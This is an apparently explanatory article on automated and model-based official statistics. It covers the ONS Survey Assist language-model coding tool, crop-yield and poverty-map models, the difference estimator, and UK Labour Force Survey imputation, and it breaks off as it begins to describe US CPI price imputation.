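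Retrieval also limits accuracy, because the language model chooses only from the shortlist. If the right code reaches the shortlist 90% of the time, and the model then picks it 80% of the time, the final code is right in 72% of cases. Even if the model always picked the right code when it was on the shortlist, accuracy would be only 90%. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, noticed that codes for jobs "not elsewhere classified" seldom appeared in a shortlist of 20, because people don't describe their work that way. They added the closest such code to every list. A closed question can also steer the respondent toward a wrong code if its options come from a shortlist without the right one.

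Survey Assist grew out of an earlier ONS experiment. According to Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI*, staff tested the same design on thousands of survey responses from October 2023 to March 2024, using a Google Gemini model. The model agreed with the office's human coders slightly more often than a logistic regression did. Giving it the whole index, or letting it rely on its own knowledge of the codes, worked less well than giving it a shortlist.

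The comparison included only answers that the human coders could code, so it left out many of the vague answers that Survey Assist is meant for. The staff had not yet evaluated the follow-up questions.

### Checking the tool in live use

During development, human coders check the tool's codes. The ONS does not expect to continue these checks once the tool goes live, because of the volume of answers. The new survey could contact up to 270,000 households a quarter and asks about every household member, although many households will not respond and many answers will need no follow-up.

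Volume is a good reason not to review every code, but the ONS could still review a sample. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put a trained coder's output at about 2,700 job descriptions a month. At that rate, three coders could each code the same random sample of 1,000 live cases in little more than one person-month in total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used this design for injury coding in 2017. Such a review would not measure the error rate of each detailed code, but it would show whether the tool was getting worse overall.

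Instead, the ONS plans to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of responses that people have already coded. The tool uses a Google language model without further training, and Google updates the model from time to time. The regular runs will show whether the same answers start to produce different codes after an update. The record names Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, so the ONS will probably need this check before the tool goes live.

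A fixed set is less useful for guarding against drift, because its answers never change. It also contains no respondents who can answer a new question. During development, the ONS is using past answers to create artificial "personas" that reply to the model's questions, to test whether the questions are sensible. This test cannot show how often real people misunderstand a question, skip it or close the page.

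Respondents do not see the codes they receive and cannot correct them, which is also true of the current surveys. The ONS adds that it may be unable to identify errors once it has compiled the data, because it cannot go back and ask people. The ONS could repair the 2021 data because it could recode people's answers. To repair Survey Assist's errors in the same way, it would need to keep each question, each reply and a record of the model version used.

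According to the official record, analysts are responsible for judging whether the totals are plausible and for investigating industries that look over- or under-represented before publication. The experience of 2021 suggests this check would catch large errors but miss many detailed ones. Outsiders can inspect some of the work because the ONS is publishing the code of the program around the language model, but the model itself remains with Google.

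As of late 2026, the ONS does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for Survey Assist. The 2025 record listed it as "pre-deployment" and planned in-person tests with tens of people, followed by a controlled online test with thousands of volunteers. In April 2026 the regulator, OSR, still listed the accuracy of industry and occupation codes from online answers among the new survey's unsolved problems in *Progress against 2025 recommendations*. In August, two ONS directors, McKeown and Lambert (2026), reported in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* that the survey was not ready to replace the old one, and again listed industry and occupation data among the issues to resolve. They expect another full assessment in July 2027 and, if that goes well, a switch in November 2027.

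### Tests of language models elsewhere

With no results for Survey Assist, the best evidence comes from other tests of models on the same kind of task. Langezaal and colleagues cite studies in which expert coders agreed on the occupation code in only 42% to 71% of cases, so the human standard is lower than one might expect.

| Test | What the model read | Model agrees with expert code | Human comparison |
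|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, occupation (436 codes) | Interviewers' notes | 60–63% | Interviewers: 51% |
| Zambia, industry (419 codes) | Interviewers' notes | 57–66% | Interviewers: 48% |
| Health study in Asia, occupation (390 codes) | Job descriptions | 42.6% | Two coders agree: 51–56% |
| US Census Bureau, occupation (565 codes) | Survey answers | 81% | – |
| US Census Bureau, occupation (565 codes) | Tax forms | 42% | – |

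The rows are not directly comparable, because the classifications, languages and standards of a correct code all differ.

In the Zambian test, Rossow and colleagues took 1,000 responses from the country's 2023 Labour Force Survey, which senior staff at the statistical office had recoded. They used retrieval, as the ONS does, with a shortlist of 20 codes, and gave each language model 11 worked examples of difficult cases. The models beat the interviewers' original coding by 10 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest of the models that did well, cost about a dollar per 1,000 people.

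Part of this lead may come from the design of the test. The interviewers heard people describe their work but often wrote down only a few words, and the models worked from those words. If an interviewer chose a code because of something they heard but did not write down, the test may have marked a better-informed choice as wrong. Rossow and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the spoken and written answers, and advise interviewers to take much fuller notes.

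Rossow and colleagues then ran GPT-5 mini on the jobs of all 7,701 employed people in the 2022 survey. The model's coding raised the share in service occupations from 27.7% to 32.8%, and lowered manufacturing's share of employment from 9.4% to 7.7% and agriculture's from 25.4% to 23.7%. These shifts are far larger than any that the ONS's fault caused in a broad group. The researchers read them as a sign that Zambia has moved further toward a service economy than its official figures suggest.

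That may be true, since the models also did better than the interviewers on the first digit of the occupation code. But a more accurate coder can still produce a biased count. The 1,000 cases with expert codes could show whether the model puts too many people in services, and the office could use them to correct the shares. If Zambia adopts the model without recoding earlier years, the share of workers in services will appear to jump by five percentage points when nothing in the economy has changed.

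A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the text it is given. At the Census Bureau, Beckhusen and colleagues matched people's answers to the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, with the occupations on their tax returns. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict the official code. The model agreed with the experts on 81% of the survey answers but only 42% of the tax-form entries. Part of the gap comes from the data. The tax returns covered 2018 and the survey took place in 2019, so some people had changed jobs, and only about half of the paired entries were similar in meaning.

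Older coding tools also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Langezaal and colleagues report accuracies of 46% to 79% when developers test them on data like their training data, and 17% to 26% on data from elsewhere. Their system, which combines retrieval with a language model and needs no expert-coded examples, scored 42.6% on 36,062 job descriptions. This is well above the older tools' results on unfamiliar data but below the agreement between human coders. The codes were intended for estimating exposure to workplace hazards, and those estimates were right in 90% to 99% of cases, because a wrong code often belongs to a job with similar hazards.

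*SOCbot* (2026), a working paper published in April, reports the test closest to what the ONS has in mind. SOCbot is a language model inside the questionnaire software that codes a person's job title during the interview and asks about tasks, industry or qualifications if the title is not enough. It agreed with other coders about as well as trained humans did, and the method proved feasible in large surveys. This is encouraging, but human coders set such a low standard that SOCbot could match them and still get many codes wrong.

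Language models also have faults that a lookup index does not. Kononykhina and Schierholz (2025) found that changing the capitalization of a job description, or using the male or female form of a job title, could change the suggested code. Two nurses could therefore receive different occupation codes if one wrote "nurse" and the other "NURSE". But the method suggested the right occupation in 45% of cases where another coding tool offered none.

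### The case for asking a second question

The strongest argument for Survey Assist is that the new survey is already designed to code answers automatically, without human review, so the AI tool is not the reason for the loss of human coders. Survey Assist can ask people what they meant, whereas a program without that ability has to guess a code or leave the answer uncoded.

Suppose 100 people type "school", of whom 60 work in primary schools and 40 in secondary schools. If the program gives all of them the most likely code, 60 codes are right and the count of secondary school workers is zero. Now suppose 80 of them answer a follow-up question, and the tool codes 90% of those correctly. If the other 20 still get the most likely code, about 84 codes are right and the count of secondary school workers is about 34. If the program instead leaves vague answers uncoded, the ONS has to assume that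 people who describe their work vaguely have the same mix of jobs as everyone else.

A better language model cannot make up for a vague answer. In Zambia, some notes read only "Retail Sale of Meat Products", but the right industry code depends on whether the shop specializes in food. Rossow and colleagues concluded that their models had reached the limit of what the written answers allowed.

The main drawback is that extra questions take time. The core of the new survey takes a household about 15 minutes on average, and some people may give up when asked another question about their job. If those people differ from the rest, the tool could improve a detailed figure but make the headline unemployment rate less accurate. The ONS plans to measure how many people drop out, possibly on a smaller survey first, and to use the tool in only one section of the questionnaire at first. It also intends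 to label the questions as AI-generated and let people skip them.

### The next change of classification

The 2021 fault came with a new classification, and two more are planned. The ONS has published a new industry classification and expects to finish mapping the old codes to it by the end of 2026, although updating its systems will take several years. In February 2026 it also began consulting on the occupational classification, according to Daily Research News Online's *ONS Revising UK's Business and Occupation Codes* (2026).

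Survey Assist should handle such a change more easily than a program that learns from past cases, such as the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for injuries. Survey Assist takes its codes from the official index, so the ONS can swap in the new index without retraining anything. The fixed test set is harder to replace. Where one old code splits into several new ones, only a person reading the original answer can tell which is right. Until coders have recoded those answers, the ONS will have no reliable measure of the tool's errors.

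The ONS could also code the same people's answers under both classifications before it publishes anything, and look for moves between occupations that the new definitions do not explain. It did much the same in 2022 to assess the damage from the fault, using interviews that were all complete by the end of March 2021, more than a year before the announcement.

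## Crop yields and poverty maps estimated by machine learning

A model can estimate a statistic for a field or village where nobody was surveyed, whereas automated coding of job titles or injury reports works from words that somebody supplied. Statistics Canada uses a model to estimate crop yields every summer, and researchers use models to map poverty in countries with few household surveys. The crop estimates can be checked a few weeks after they come out, when farmers report their actual harvest, but there may be no census to check a poverty map against for years.

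### From a satellite image to a crop yield

Statistics Canada used to ask farmers for their expected yields in July and September and their harvested yields in November. In 2016 it dropped the September survey and published a model's estimates instead. *Crop Yield Modelling Using Remote Sensing, Agroclimatic Data and Statistical Survey Data* (Reichert, Bédard and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first for any statistical agency. The change saved about $150,000 and brought the figures out earlier, according to *The Evolution of the Use of Satellite and Administrative Data* (Nkwimi Tchahou, Mohl and colleagues, 2022). Since 2020 a model has replaced the July survey too. Farmers still report their sown area in June and their final yields in November, as Statistics Canada's *Field Crop Reporting Series* explains.

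The main input is a measure of how green the fields look from space. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a satellite that records both can calculate the Normalized Difference Vegetation Index (NDVI):

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

On the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), a dense crop that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 8% of red light scores 0.72, while bare soil that reflects 30% of near-infrared light and 25% of red light scores 0.09.

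In the original model, Statistics Canada calculated this index every week for each crop in each of 82 farming regions. It added temperature, rainfall and similar data from 416 weather stations, and results from the July survey. This gave about 80 possible predictors, but the satellite record went back only to 1987. With 80 predictors, a formula can fit 29 past harvests perfectly and still predict the next one badly. The office therefore chose at most five predictors using LASSO, a simple machine-learning method that penalizes large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. It then fitted a formula that gives unusual years less influence, and used it to predict the yield that the November survey would report. The provincial and national averages gave more weight to larger sown areas.

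Statistics Canada's *An Integrated Crop Yield Model* describes a more detailed version that the office built for Manitoba and later Saskatchewan. It predicts the yield of individual land parcels of up to 160 acres, using sharper satellite images and the yields that farmers reported to the provincial crop insurer over the previous ten seasons. It uses only parcels with at least 145 acres of one crop, because otherwise it is unclear which crop the satellite images show. In Manitoba this rule excludes about two thirds of the parcels and half of the sown area.

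The office then adjusts for the smaller fields. Past insurance records show, for example, that barley yields 12% less on them, so the office lowers their share of the estimate. It makes no adjustment for uninsured land, which it assumes has the same yield as insured land. That assumption has little effect on the canola estimate, because farmers leave only about 3% of the canola area uninsured, but it matters more for barley, where the figure is 13%.

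### A smaller bias and some worse years

The office tested the Manitoba model on the harvests of 2010 to 2018. Each estimate used only the ten seasons before it, so the test imitated real use. The table compares the early-season estimates with the yields that farmers later reported to the insurer. The typical error is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low.

| Crop | Average error, July survey | Average error, model | Typical error, July survey | Typical error, model | Worst year, July survey | Worst year, model |
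|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canola | −9.8% | +1.2% | 13.2% | 9.7% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Spring wheat | −12.6% | −6.3% | 12.6% | 9.7% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| Soybeans | −7.3% | +2.7% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 17.3% | 30.1% |
| Barley | +2.0% | +1.6% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 35.6% | 25.9% |

For spring wheat, the average error and the typical error in farmers' July expectations are the same size, so the expectations were too low every year. The model removes much of this bias, but its typical errors are only slightly smaller than the survey's, and its worst year was worse than the survey's for both canola and soybeans. The test also slightly favors the model, because the model was trained to predict the insurer's figures, while the July survey was meant to measure all farms, insured or not.

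In 2015, the original model was tested alongside the September survey, before the harvest results were known. The model and the survey were each closer to the November result for seven crops, and they tied on durum wheat. Both underestimated canola by more than 17%. Reichert and colleagues found that over the full period from 1987, the two methods had errors of similar size, but the model's largest errors were more extreme.

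A linear formula fitted to ordinary years provides little basis for estimating yields in an extreme year. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues say that the model performed poorly in 2021, when a severe drought hit the Prairies. Statistics Canada has also tested XGBoost, a more flexible method that adds up many small decision trees, and found the results promising. But XGBoost doesn't solve the drought problem, because decision trees cannot predict yields outside the range in their training data.

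### How sure the model is

Statistics Canada publishes a Manitoba yield only if the model's coefficient of variation, its estimated error as a percentage of the yield, is 35% or less. This rule can miss large errors. The model's early-season estimates for lentils, a rare crop in Manitoba, were on average 111% too high, yet their average coefficient of variation was 19%, slightly lower than canola's, so on that figure they would pass. The coefficient measures how much yields vary around the model's formula, so it can be low even when the formula is wrong.

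More flexible models make the uncertainty even harder to calculate. *Measuring the Accuracy of a Prediction for a Finite Population Mean* (Dasylva, Beaumont and colleagues, 2023) tested one approach on 619 observations of spring wheat yields. The approach treats a fitted model as correct and uses it to simulate past and current yields many times. For each simulation, it retrains the prediction model on the past yields and measures its error in predicting the current ones.

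The approach worked well when its assumptions about the truth were correct. In one test, the simulated true values came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Estimating the uncertainty with the same kind of forest gave a mean squared error estimate that was 5.5% too high. Changing one setting of the forest made the estimate 128% too high, and using a linear formula made it 346% too high. An office working with real crops does not know which choice is right.

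### The December check

The November survey is the best protection for users because it gives the office a benchmark every year. The table compares the model's figures with the survey's for the last two harvests, in millions of tonnes.

| Harvest | Model, September | Farm survey, December | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 2025 | 36.6 | 40.0 | −8% |
| Canola, 2025 | 20.0 | 21.8 | −8% |
| Barley, 2025 | 8.2 | 9.7 | −16% |
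| Corn, 2025 | 15.5 | 14.9 | +4% |
| Canola, 2026 | 22.1 | 20.3 | +9% |

Statistics Canada's *Model-based principal field crop estimates, August 2025* (2025) estimated that wheat production would rise by 1.9% from the year before. The survey reported in its *November estimates of production of principal field crops* found a rise of 11.2%. Rain late in the growing season had considerably improved conditions in the west, according to the agency's *Production of principal field crops, November 2025* (2025).

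The office's first canola estimate was too low in 2025 but too high in 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian wheat production drops, canola output flat, StatCan says* (2026) reported that the office made the 2026 estimate before two weeks of wet weather slowed the harvest, and that it usually raises its figures after this first report. A trader who expected the same 9% correction as in 2025 would have predicted 24.1 million tonnes. The survey result, based on about 27,200 farms, was 20.3 million, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta wheat production falls 7.3 per cent and canola harvest declines* (2026).

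The November survey is also imperfect. Statistics Canada revises its results for up to two years, and has already raised the 2025 canola figure from 21.8 to 22.2 million tonnes. But the survey is much closer to the harvest than the model is, and anyone can compare the two every December. The model also learns from the survey's figures, so if Statistics Canada dropped the survey to save more money, the original model would lose both its training data and its main test.

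Statistics Canada also depends on the insurers for data. It has to keep negotiating for access, and in return it gives them its yield estimates for individual fields during the season. Nkwimi Tchahou and colleagues warn that estimates for individual farms can be less reliable than the totals. A farmer whose insurance payment depends on the reported yield may also have reason to understate it. If many farmers did so, the model would learn to predict yields that are too low, and the November survey could reveal the gap.

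### Mapping poverty without interviews

A government that wants to send aid to its poorest villages needs a poverty estimate for each village, but a national survey usually reaches only a few of them. The standard method is to combine the survey with a census. Statisticians use the survey to estimate how a household's spending relates to traits such as its size and schooling, then use that relationship to predict spending for every household in the census. The results can take several years to produce, and they become more out of date until the next census.

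A machine-learning poverty map replaces the census with data that cover the whole country all the time. For each place where a survey has measured poverty, a neural network turns a satellite image into a list of numbers, and a formula links those numbers to the survey results. Developers then apply the formula everywhere else. Because few places have survey results, some teams first train the network to predict how bright each place is at night, for which there are plenty of examples. Others have a program pick out cars, roofs and crops in the images. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reviews maps that use mobile phone and social media data.

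An early poverty map of Mexico shows the kind of accuracy to expect. Its best models explained 57% of the variation in poverty among the 10% of places set aside for testing, according to *Poverty Mapping Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). They did worse outside that sample, which matters because the map is meant to describe places outside it.

Test results can look too good partly because neighboring villages resemble each other. If developers set aside test villages at random, most of those villages have close neighbors in the training data, and the model can do well by recognizing the district. Setting aside whole districts or provinces makes the test harder. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) used both district and province groupings to check a map of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative areas, which a random forest had produced from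 phone and satellite data.

There are also problems with the data used to check the maps. The Sri Lankan evaluation compared the map with an index from the 2012 census, which was 14 years old when the study came out. The index also measures something close to assets, while poverty lines usually refer to consumption, which can fall sharply after a bad harvest even if a family's assets stay the same.

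Developers without a census compare their map with survey results for each area, which are noisy. Suppose the true poverty rate averages 40% across areas, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the survey interviews 20 households in each area. Each survey result then has a standard error of about 11 points from sampling alone. This error adds to the variation between areas, so even a perfect map would explain only about 65% of the variation in the survey results. A less accurate map could look better than a more accurate one by luck, or because it shared an error with the survey.

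### Why the poorest places look less poor

A model that explains only part of the variation in poverty also flattens the map. It gives similar predictions to places that look alike from above, so its predictions vary less than the true rates. If it minimizes the average squared error and explains 57% of the variation, then on average it puts each area only 57% as far from the national average as it really is. With the figures above, this gives:

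| True poverty rate | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 57% |

The map overstates poverty in the richest areas and understates it in the poorest. An ordinary check can miss this, because a survey of all the areas mapped at 57% would find a true average of 57%. The error appears only when someone starts with the areas that are truly poorest and looks up their predictions, which requires knowing the true poverty levels.

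Suppose an aid program covers every area with a poverty rate above 60%, and the rates follow a bell curve. Out of 1,000 areas, about 91 actually qualify, but the map shows only about 39 above 60%. Based on the map, the program would seem to need less than half the money it actually needs.

A program that gives a fixed budget to the areas ranked poorest avoids this problem, because pulling all the predictions toward the average by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. Errors in individual predictions still change the order. Under the same assumptions, a program for the poorest 100 of the 1,000 areas would reach about 52 of them and give the other 48 places to less poor areas. Choosing at random would reach 10. Whether the predictions work better than an old census depends on how much the country has changed since the census.

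The flattening can also differ between groups. If a model separates towns from countryside well but cannot tell a poor district from a rich one inside a city, it will give a slum a poverty rate close to the city's average, and the slum will lose its aid to an average village. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) studies such errors along urban and rural lines in ten countries and shows that they affect policies that rely on the maps. The Sri Lankan evaluation found that errors were related to how much an area contrasts with its neighbors ("spatial isolation bias"). This matters for aid programs, which need detailed maps to find poor pockets in prosperous regions.

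A ministry could also choose whichever of several plausible maps favors its preferred region. It could do this without falsifying anything, and there would be no December farm survey to check the map against.

### Correcting the predictions with a sample

An office can protect a total from a bad model by making a model-assisted estimate. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, set out the formula, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

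estimated total = sum of the predictions for everyone + sum over the sample of weight × (true value − prediction)

A unit's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a region has 1,000 farms, and a model's predictions for them add up to 52,000 tonnes of wheat. The office visits a random sample of 50 farms and measures their harvests. Each farm had a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so each has a weight of 20. Across the 50 farms, the measured harvests total 100 tonnes less than the predictions. The correction is 20 × −100 = −2,000 tonnes, so the corrected estimate is 50,000 tonnes.

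This works because, over all the samples that the office might have drawn, the weighted errors in the sample add up on average to the errors of all 1,000 farms. A farm with a 1-in-20 chance of selection contributes 20 times its error in one sample out of 20 and nothing in the others, which averages out to its error. So the estimate is on average:

sum of predictions + (sum of true values − sum of predictions) = sum of true values

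The predictions cancel even if they are inaccurate, provided that the office fixed them before drawing the sample and every farm had some chance of selection.

A small example shows the harm a bad model does. Three farms harvest 40, 50 and 60 tonnes, 150 in all, and the office visits one at random and gives its harvest a weight of 3.

| Farm visited | Estimate with sensible predictions (42, 49, 62) | Estimate with absurd predictions (100, 0, 10) |
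|---|---|---|
| First | 153 − 6 = 147 | 110 − 180 = −70 |
| Second | 153 + 3 = 156 | 110 + 150 = 260 |
| Third | 153 − 6 = 147 | 110 + 150 = 260 |
| Average | 150 | 150 |

Both models give the right total on average, but one of them can produce a harvest of minus 70 tonnes.

In the larger example, suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes per farm. The estimate of 50,000 then has a 95% margin of error of about 2,700 tonnes. If the harvests themselves have a standard deviation of 30 tonnes, the same 50 visits without the model would give a margin of about 8,100, and the office would have to visit about 320 farms to bring it down to 2,700. The correction of −2,000 could partly be luck, because a sample of 50 could show an error of that size even if the predictions had no bias.

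Statistics Canada cannot use this method for its September figures, because most farmers do not yet know their final yields. It could use the method in November, with the survey as the sample, to get a more precise final figure or to visit fewer farms.

### When the same sample trains the model

An office rarely has separate samples for training a model and correcting it. If it uses the same 50 farms for both, a very flexible model can memorize them, so that all 50 errors are zero. The office would then make no correction and report zero uncertainty, however wrong the predictions were for the other 950 farms.

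Cross-fitting prevents this. The office divides all 1,000 farms at random into, say, five groups of 200, each with about 10 of the sampled farms. To predict the harvests in one group, it trains the model only on the 40 or so sampled farms in the other four. It does the same for each group in turn, so every error is measured on a farm the model had not seen. Dagdoug and Haziza show that when the office selects each farm independently, the corrected total is exactly right on average. With a sample of fixed size, a small bias remains unless the office also adjusts the selection chances.

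Prediction-powered inference, a method from machine-learning research, applies the same idea when researchers have careful measurements for a few cases and predictions for many. To estimate an average, it takes the average prediction over all cases and adds the average error (measured value minus prediction) among the measured ones. This equals the difference estimator divided by the number of cases. The method also covers other quantities, such as the slope of a trend, and the predictions can come from any source, including a language model that answers survey questions. A later version multiplies the predictions by a factor that shrinks toward zero if they are useless, so a bad model does little harm to the estimate.

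An office can also leave the predictions uncorrected and use the sample to estimate how wrong they are. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) describes how Statistics Spain does this. The office repeatedly splits the sample into one part that trains the algorithm and another that tests it, and uses the known selection chances to estimate the bias and mean squared error. In a simulation with 1,000 units and a sample of 100, the model deliberately left out one of the two factors that mattered, but its mean squared error was still less than half that of the usual estimate without a model. The drawback is computing time, since the simulation trained the model 1,000 times for each sample.

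### What a correction cannot reach

All these methods need a representative sample. Suppose hail hit half of the 50 farms in the example. The model had no data on the hail, so on average it overestimated the harvest of those farms by 6 tonnes and underestimated the others by 2. If all 50 farms answer, the errors add up to −100 tonnes and the estimate is 50,000 tonnes. If the farmers with hail damage do not answer, the office has only 25 farms, with an average error of +2 tonnes, and gives each a weight of 40. The correction becomes +2,000 tonnes and the estimate 54,000, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 52,000.

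The office can try to estimate each farm's chance of answering, but then the result again depends on a model. Farms missing from the office's list are a bigger problem, because they have no chance of selection and no weight can represent them. Tan and colleagues point out that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is most severe, so the correction is weakest in the places that matter most for poverty maps.

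A correct national total also says little about a single village. The 50 farms might include five from a given district, too few to show whether the model is wrong there, and none at all from another. For small areas with some interviews, statisticians therefore usually average the survey result and the model's prediction, with this weight on the survey:

weight = model error variance / (model error variance + sampling variance)

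In the poverty example, a model that explains 57% of the variation has a typical error of about 10 points, and 20 interviews have a standard error of about 11. When the two are combined, the survey result gets a weight of about 45%. If the interviews put poverty at 60% and the map puts it at 50%, the combined estimate is about 54%, with a typical error of about 7 points. In practice, survey teams tend to interview neighbors, who resemble each other, so the survey should get somewhat less weight.

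For an area without interviews, the estimate is only the model's prediction. Its margin of error has to be calculated from areas that had interviews, and it will be too narrow if the unsurveyed areas are poorer, more remote or otherwise different. Readers can't tell the two kinds of area apart if the map colors them the same way, so the producer should mark which areas had interviews.

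## Missing answers filled in by estimates, in UK jobs data and US inflation

Crop and poverty models estimate figures for places that no survey has reached. Statistical offices also estimate missing data in ordinary surveys, when people did not answer this time or nobody collected a price. The UK jobs figures and the US consumer price index both relied heavily on such estimates in 2025 and 2026, and in both cases the rule for filling the gaps affected how much the published figures moved.

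The UK's employment and unemployment rates come from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews each household five times, 13 weeks apart. Its response rate fell from 47.6% in the summer of 2013 to as low as 14.6% a decade later, according to Thomas (2026), in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*. By the third quarter of 2023 the dataset held about 44,000 people, down from 84,000 at the end of 2019. The ONS suspended the estimates due that October because of concerns about their quality. In their place, users apparently got the last survey results, updated using changes in the number of employee jobs in tax records, according to the Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics*. The suspension lasted until February 2024, and the figures lost their official accreditation. McKeown and Lambert write that the ONS doesn't plan to seek accreditation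 again for this survey but will seek it for the online replacement.

The ONS hired interviewers, paid respondents more and approached more households. By the first quarter of 2026 the dataset had recovered to 80,078 people, but the response rate in Great Britain was only 25.1%, according to the ONS. Part of the recovery comes from approaching more households, which does not reduce bias from nonresponse.

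### One missed interview

The ONS got new answers for 68,845 of the 80,078 people, though another member of the household answered for more than a third of the adults among them. For the other 11,233 people, or 14%, the ONS copied the answers from the previous quarter. It does this for households that it could not contact, or that turned the interviewer away because of their circumstances at the time, but not for those that refused outright. It copies a person's answers only once, and anyone who misses a second interview in a row leaves the dataset.

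ONS gives two reasons for the rule. Most people's situation changes little in three months, so the last answer is a good guide to the current one. The copied record is also consistent because the person's job, industry and hours all come from the same interview.

The drawback is that a copied answer cannot show a change. If c is the share of people whose answers are carried forward, and they are otherwise like everyone else, then

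published rate = (1 − c) × this quarter's true rate + c × last quarter's true rate

Suppose c is a quarter and unemployment rises from 5.0% to 5.4%. The published rate is 0.75 × 5.4 + 0.25 × 5.0 = 5.3%, so a rise of 0.4 points comes out as 0.3. The missing tenth turns up a quarter later:

| Quarter | True rate | Published rate | True change | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | – | – |
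| 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 5.1% | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | −0.1 |

In the third quarter, the published rate is still rising although unemployment itself has stopped rising. A central bank watching for turning points would see this one late.

The real effect may be larger, because people who drop out differ slightly from those who keep answering. Among people first interviewed in early 2025, 2.2% of those who later dropped out had been unemployed, compared with 1.8% of those who answered every time. Someone who loses a job and moves house is hard to find, so the rule can leave them recorded as employed for another quarter.

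### The interviews missed in May 2026

At the start of May 2026, a mistake in the ONS's operational systems moved too many telephone interviewers from the Labour Force Survey to its replacement, the online survey for which the ONS is building Survey Assist. *Learning from an operational issue temporarily impacting LFS data* (Benford, 2026) reports that this reduced responses from May 3 to June 10, with some effects until June 17. Interviewers completed about 1,200 fewer repeat household interviews, a drop of 19%. Benford, the ONS director responsible for these surveys, apologized and regretted that the office had not noticed the mistake sooner.

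The missing answers did not show in the size of the dataset, which stayed at about 80,000 people because the rule filled the gap with last quarter's answers. Similarly, in the second quarter of 2025, the dataset had grown while the number of interviews fell. Anyone judging how well the survey is doing needs the count without imputed cases, which the ONS publishes in a separate quarterly report.

Benford warned that the extra imputation would probably "artificially dampen" changes between periods. The ONS estimates that the mistake added about 4,000 carried-forward people. If the usual number was still about 11,000, the share carried forward rose from 14% to about 19%. Under the formula, a true rise of 0.4 points would then have been measured as 0.32 instead of 0.34. On these figures, the ordinary rule, which the ONS applies every quarter, removes nearly three times as much of the change as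 the mistake did.

The ONS published the affected figures, for March to May, on July 21, along with two tests. In the first, staff simulated the same problem in three earlier periods. They picked repeat respondents who resembled the people missed in 2026, replaced their real answers with those from the quarter before, and recalculated the rates, repeating this 10,000 times for each period. On average the employment, unemployment and inactivity rates moved by 0.03 points or less, and they rarely moved by more than 0.1. The test is well designed because the true answers were known. But the periods were fairly calm, so it cannot show how accurate the rule would have been during a sudden rise in unemployment.

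For the second test, staff deleted 4,000 randomly chosen carried-forward people from the 2026 data and reweighted the rest. The unemployment rate fell from 4.87% to 4.76%, which changes the rounded figure from 4.9% to 4.8%, and the employment rate rose from 75.04% to 75.22%. The ONS calls the effect on the headline rates minimal, and some of the difference is probably chance, since deleting a different random 4,000 would have given a different result.

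The effect on hours worked was larger. In the simulations, average weekly hours were off by up to 0.06 hours, perhaps because the missing weeks included a public holiday and a school break while the copied answers came from a period with fewer holidays. That is less than four minutes per worker, but across roughly 34 million workers it adds up to about two million hours a week. Productivity is output divided by hours, so the ONS said it would ask users whether to correct the hours before it published the next productivity figures in August.

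### Borrowing an answer from someone else

The ONS has already tried a method that does not copy old answers. In June 2020, when the furlough scheme was paying millions of people to stay at home, it began to publish extra figures on hours that used donor imputation. The program looked for people who had answered in the current quarter and had matched the missing person in the previous quarter on employment status, industry, broad occupation, full-time or part-time work, sex, region and age group. Of these, it chose the person closest on age, ethnicity and previous hours, and copied that person's current status and hours.

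The rule for "closest" divides the difference in age by 14 and the difference in weekly hours by 97. If the ONS adds the two results, a one-year difference in age counts as much as a difference of about seven hours of work a week, which is an odd choice in a method meant to estimate hours. Anyone can raise this objection because the ONS published the divisors.

From 2018 to 2022, the two methods never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points on the employment rate or 0.2 on unemployment. But in April to June 2020, the donor method put total weekly hours 63 million below the official estimate. For hotels and restaurants, its estimate of average hours was 33.8% lower. Many of those workers still had a job but were working zero hours, while the carried-forward answers described a normal week before the lockdown. The ONS wrote that the official method introduces "an element of inertia into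 the estimates."

The ONS stopped publishing the donor figures in November 2022 because the two methods were again giving similar results and the donor method would have been hard to build into its systems. That is a weak reason to drop the method, because it was always going to make little difference in calm quarters, and the argument for it is that it would help in the next shock. The ONS said it would study the method for the new survey. In April 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation noted that the ONS had described a plan to combine imputation with weighting in that survey, but had not said when it would publish the full weighting method.

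### Three ways to fill in a price

The Bureau of Labor Statistics faces the same problem with the US consumer price index. It collects prices of goods and services in one survey and rents in another. In 2025 it stopped collecting in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April and in Buffalo, New York, in June. In the other 72 areas it suspended about 15% of the sample on average. The agency said it made the cuts to "align survey workload with resource levels", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025).

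When a price is missing, BLS can fill it in three ways. BLS's *Imputation* defines the first and last, and the notes to Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) define the second:

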